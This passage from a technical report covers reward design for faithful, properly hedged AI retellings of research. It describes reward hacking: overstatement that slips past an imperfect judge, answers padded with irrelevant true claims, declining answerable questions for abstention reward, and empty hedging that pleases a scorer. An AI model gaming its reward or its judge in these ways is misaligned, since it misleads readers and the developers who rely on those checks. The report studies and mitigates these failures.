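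Editing one phrase without changing the rest is hard, because a model asked to add a hedge may also polish the sentence. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore made their test pairs by having a model add the feature and then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both texts carried traces of rewriting. *DynaCF* (2026) uses a simpler check, discarding edits that share too few words with the original and, for some subjects, edits that change a number. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs labelled as ties, made by attaching two answers to a question that neither addresses. A developer could similarly attach both coffee sentences to a study of sleep and label them a tie.

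There is some evidence that models learn fidelity better from pairs of similar texts than from pairs of dissimilar ones. Ye and colleagues trained BART to summarize news articles using pairs of its own summaries, which varied in how similar they were.

| Training pairs | Similarity of the two summaries | AlignScore after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.9 |
| The two most probable summaries from one search | 94% | 86.6 |
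| Summaries from two cautious ways of choosing words | 83% | 86.1 |
| One cautious summary and one randomly sampled | 35% | 72.0 |

Similarity may not be the only reason. Ye and colleagues note that BART learned little from the randomly sampled summaries because they were so inaccurate that it could easily distinguish them from the better ones. The gains were also much smaller for newer models, at 2.6 points for LLaMA and 0.7 for a DeepSeek model. *TrueBrief* (2026), which makes pairs by inserting errors into good summaries, likewise found that the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was smaller for larger models.

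Ye and colleagues needed no human labels. They scored each summary with two imperfect automatic measures and kept a pair of summaries only if both measures scored the same one higher, which removed 27% to 37% of pairs. This works only for errors that at least one measure can detect, so it would not help with a missing "may" if neither measure detects it.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Developers can also use matched pairs to correct a reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues, whose tests showed how heavily reward models penalize "I'm not entirely sure", fed the models pairs of hedged and plain answers. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The average difference between the lists for hedged and plain answers gives a direction, p, scaled to length one. Fein and colleagues subtract the part of h that lies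 along it:

corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

With α at 1, the correction removes that part completely. It reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models and left their average accuracy on a general benchmark at 70.1%. Afterwards, each model tended to score plain answers higher when it could identify the correct answer and hedged answers higher when it couldn't.

A similar correction for stated confidence ("confidence: high") was less reliable. At full strength, it raised the correlation between a reward model's preferred confidence label and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, which shows that removing a bias can also remove useful information.

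For retellings, this method can stop a reward model from penalizing hedges such as "may", but it can't teach the model which findings need a hedge. Teaching that still requires preference pairs judged against the source.

### A penalty, or a rule about which answers compete

Another option is to keep the engagement reward and subtract a penalty whenever a model judge flags an answer as overstated. In the earlier example, the unhedged answer had a reward advantage of 0.405. Suppose that the judge flags 80% of overstated answers and 10% of faithful ones. A penalty P then costs overstated answers 0.8P on average and faithful ones 0.1P. To cancel the advantage, it must satisfy

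0.8P − 0.1P ≥ 0.405, so P ≥ 0.405 / 0.7 ≈ 0.58

This is enough if the judge's mistakes are random, so that every overstated answer has the same 80% chance of being penalized. But judges are more likely to miss the same kinds of overstatement every time, as the early detection programs did with a dropped "may". A kind of overstatement that the judge always misses is never penalized and keeps its full advantage, so training makes it more common.

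A stricter rule rewards engagement only in answers that pass the judge. This is equivalent to penalizing the other answers so heavily that no amount of engagement can make up for it. The table compares the two approaches, using the formula for the ideal trained model. It assumes that 30% of the starting model's answers are overstated and that the judge makes the same mistake about the same answer every time.

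| Design | Overstated after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 39% | 49% | 96% |
| Penalty of 0.58 | 30% | 32% | 85% |
| Only answers that pass the judge compete | 13% | 18% | 85% |
| The same rule, with a judge that catches 99% | 0.7% | 1% | 22% |

When β is large and training stays close to the starting model, the penalty reduces overstatement by about as much as calculated, and the strict rule reduces it more. When β is 0.1, neither helps much. The judge can't detect nearly any of the remaining overstatements, so a larger penalty doesn't help. The judge would flag only about 1% of the answers from the model trained with the penalty, so a developer who trusted it would think the problem was solved.

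With the strict rule, the developer doesn't need to know how much readers like overstatement. A fixed penalty does require this, because a penalty of 0.58 is too small to offset a lead of 2. But the strict rule also throws out faithful answers that the judge wrongly flags, and those may be the liveliest. If no answer to a question passes, the model learns nothing from that question.

Both designs depend on a good judge and moderate optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies optimization through best-of-n selection and finds that, past a threshold, selecting more strongly for an imperfect reward lowers true quality. People would have to check the highest-scoring answers throughout training to find that threshold for overstatement. They could turn any overstatements the judge missed into new matched pairs to train it.

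### Rewards for factual accuracy

Whether accuracy has to cost appeal is partly an empirical question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write long factual answers. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. The full reward was

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term rewards precision. The second term rewards detail. W is 1 if a model judge rates the answer above the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count.

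The table averages the results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o decided which answers won against the original model's.

| Training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Preference training on fixed data | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Online, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
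| Online, precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Online, all three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Preference training on fixed data raised precision by 22.8 points, but the trained model's answers won only 37.8% of comparisons. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers and learns from the rewards they receive. When the reward combined precision and quality, online training raised precision by 23.1 points and the model's answers won 54.4% of comparisons. A large gain in precision therefore doesn't have to make answers less appealing, at least to a model judge.

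Most of the improvement in win rate seems to come from the reward rather than from online training. Online training that rewarded only precision had a win rate of 43.5%, about 6 points higher than training on fixed data. Adding a quality term to the reward raised it about 11 more points, to 54.4%. The abstract attributes the improvement to a three-part reward, but this version had no reward for detail.

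The fourth row shows how a model can exploit an incomplete reward. The answers contained more true claims than before, but many were irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model that had little to say about the lawyer Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Ye and colleagues' more faithful summaries had a related problem. A ChatGPT judge preferred them to the original models' summaries in only one of eight comparisons, apparently because the original models included more detail.

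Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results, partly because checking one long answer costs about $4. A 54.4% win rate from GPT-4o also doesn't show that readers would find the answers more engaging.

Precision doesn't measure hedging or scope either. If a health site says that coffee prevents strokes, a retelling of the nurses' study could make the same claim without lowering its precision score. To limit overstatement, a developer would have to keep the quality term and replace the precision term with scores for causal strength, certainty and scope.

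### Rewards for matching words to confidence

A reward that counts only correct answers encourages bluffing. As *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) explains, if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1, and use the reward

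C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out to p² − (q − p)². The model earns most by stating its true chance of being right, and by choosing the answer with the highest chance. With a 60% chance, honesty earns 0.36 on average and claiming certainty earns 0.20.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining information from several paragraphs. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 compared with 0.46, so the benefit partly carried over.

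In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express uncertainty in words, which readers see more often than numbers. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how often the answers agreed, and added a matching hedge, such as "possible" for agreement between 40% and 55% or "very likely" for 80% to 90%. They then fine-tuned the model on the hedged answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between hedges and agreement and 0.5 means no relation, OLMo2 13B's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

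*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward instead. The models attach a confidence score to each sentence and earn reward mainly when the scores match how consistently they repeat the claims. They also predict how close that match is, and training gives extra weight to well-matched answers for which the prediction was accurate. Another model then turns the scores into hedges. The table uses a revised version of the same scale, averaged over ten sets of questions.

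| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Special prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning by Eikema's method | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reward without the extra weighting, scores only | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reward with the extra weighting, scores only | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, after turning scores into hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Neither model lost accuracy under the full method. GPT-5 with the special prompt reached only 0.61, so being large doesn't by itself give a model this skill. The abstract reports improvements of "up to 63%" over standard reinforcement learning. The 63% is for Qwen, which the simpler reward had made slightly worse, and the improvement for Llama was 9%.

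These rewards train a model to hedge according to its own uncertainty, but a retelling should express the same certainty as its source. If a model writes "coffee prevents strokes" in all ten samples, both methods would treat the claim as certain, even if the source hedged it. For retellings, a developer could instead penalize the squared difference in certainty between the retelling and its source. This would discourage both dropped and added hedges, but it needs a more reliable measure of certainty than the early scoring programs provided.

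### Answers too hedged to be useful

Training against overstatement can produce an answer such as "Researchers have explored possible connections between coffee and health, though the picture may be complex." A judge that checks only for overstatement would pass this answer because the study supports everything in it, even though it tells the reader nothing about the nurses or their strokes.

A hedge can accurately reflect a model's doubt and still be unhelpful. One of Eikema's trained models, asked who directed a film, answered "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." A plain "I don't know" would have been more helpful.

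A hedge is informative only if it appears more often where doubt is justified. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64.0% of models' hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40.2% of their unhedged ones, and three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The firmness of an answer's wording predicted whether it was right only slightly better than chance (0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Hedging every answer would make hedges uninformative, so developers should measure how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones, not just how often models hedge.

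Rewards can encourage empty caution. In *CoRe* (2026), a model that rewrote users' search queries learned to add clauses covering several things the user might have meant, because the relevance scorer slightly favoured the extra keywords. Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance carries a more direct risk. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.9, the model scores higher on average by declining any question it has less than a 90% chance of getting right, including those it would get right 80% of the time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining worked best, cutting wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

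The training examples matter too. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) explains that models can drift toward abstaining because it easily earns reward when the evidence is insufficient, whereas earning reward when the evidence is sufficient also requires a correct answer. It proposes adding irrelevant material to evidence that still contains the answer, so that the model practises finding the answer among distractions. For retellings, the equivalent would be to train on articles that contain firm trial results but are full of background and side issues, and to reward the model for stating those results firmly.

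Developers can also keep a model from earning more reward by making fewer claims. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) does this for summaries of patient records by rewarding coverage and restricting how the number of claims may differ between the two summaries in a training pair. Before comparing retellings of the coffee study on engagement, a developer could require each one to include who took part and what the study found about their strokes.

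*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, penalizes excess hedging directly. It multiplies the reward by

exp(−c × max(0, number of hedges − free allowance))

where c sets the severity and longer descriptions get a larger allowance. Length is the wrong guide for research, because a long report of a decisive trial may need few hedges and a one-line report of a weak correlation may need one. The allowance should come from the source. For the coffee study, that means one "may" for the idea that coffee protected the nurses, and none for the fact that the coffee drinkers had fewer strokes.
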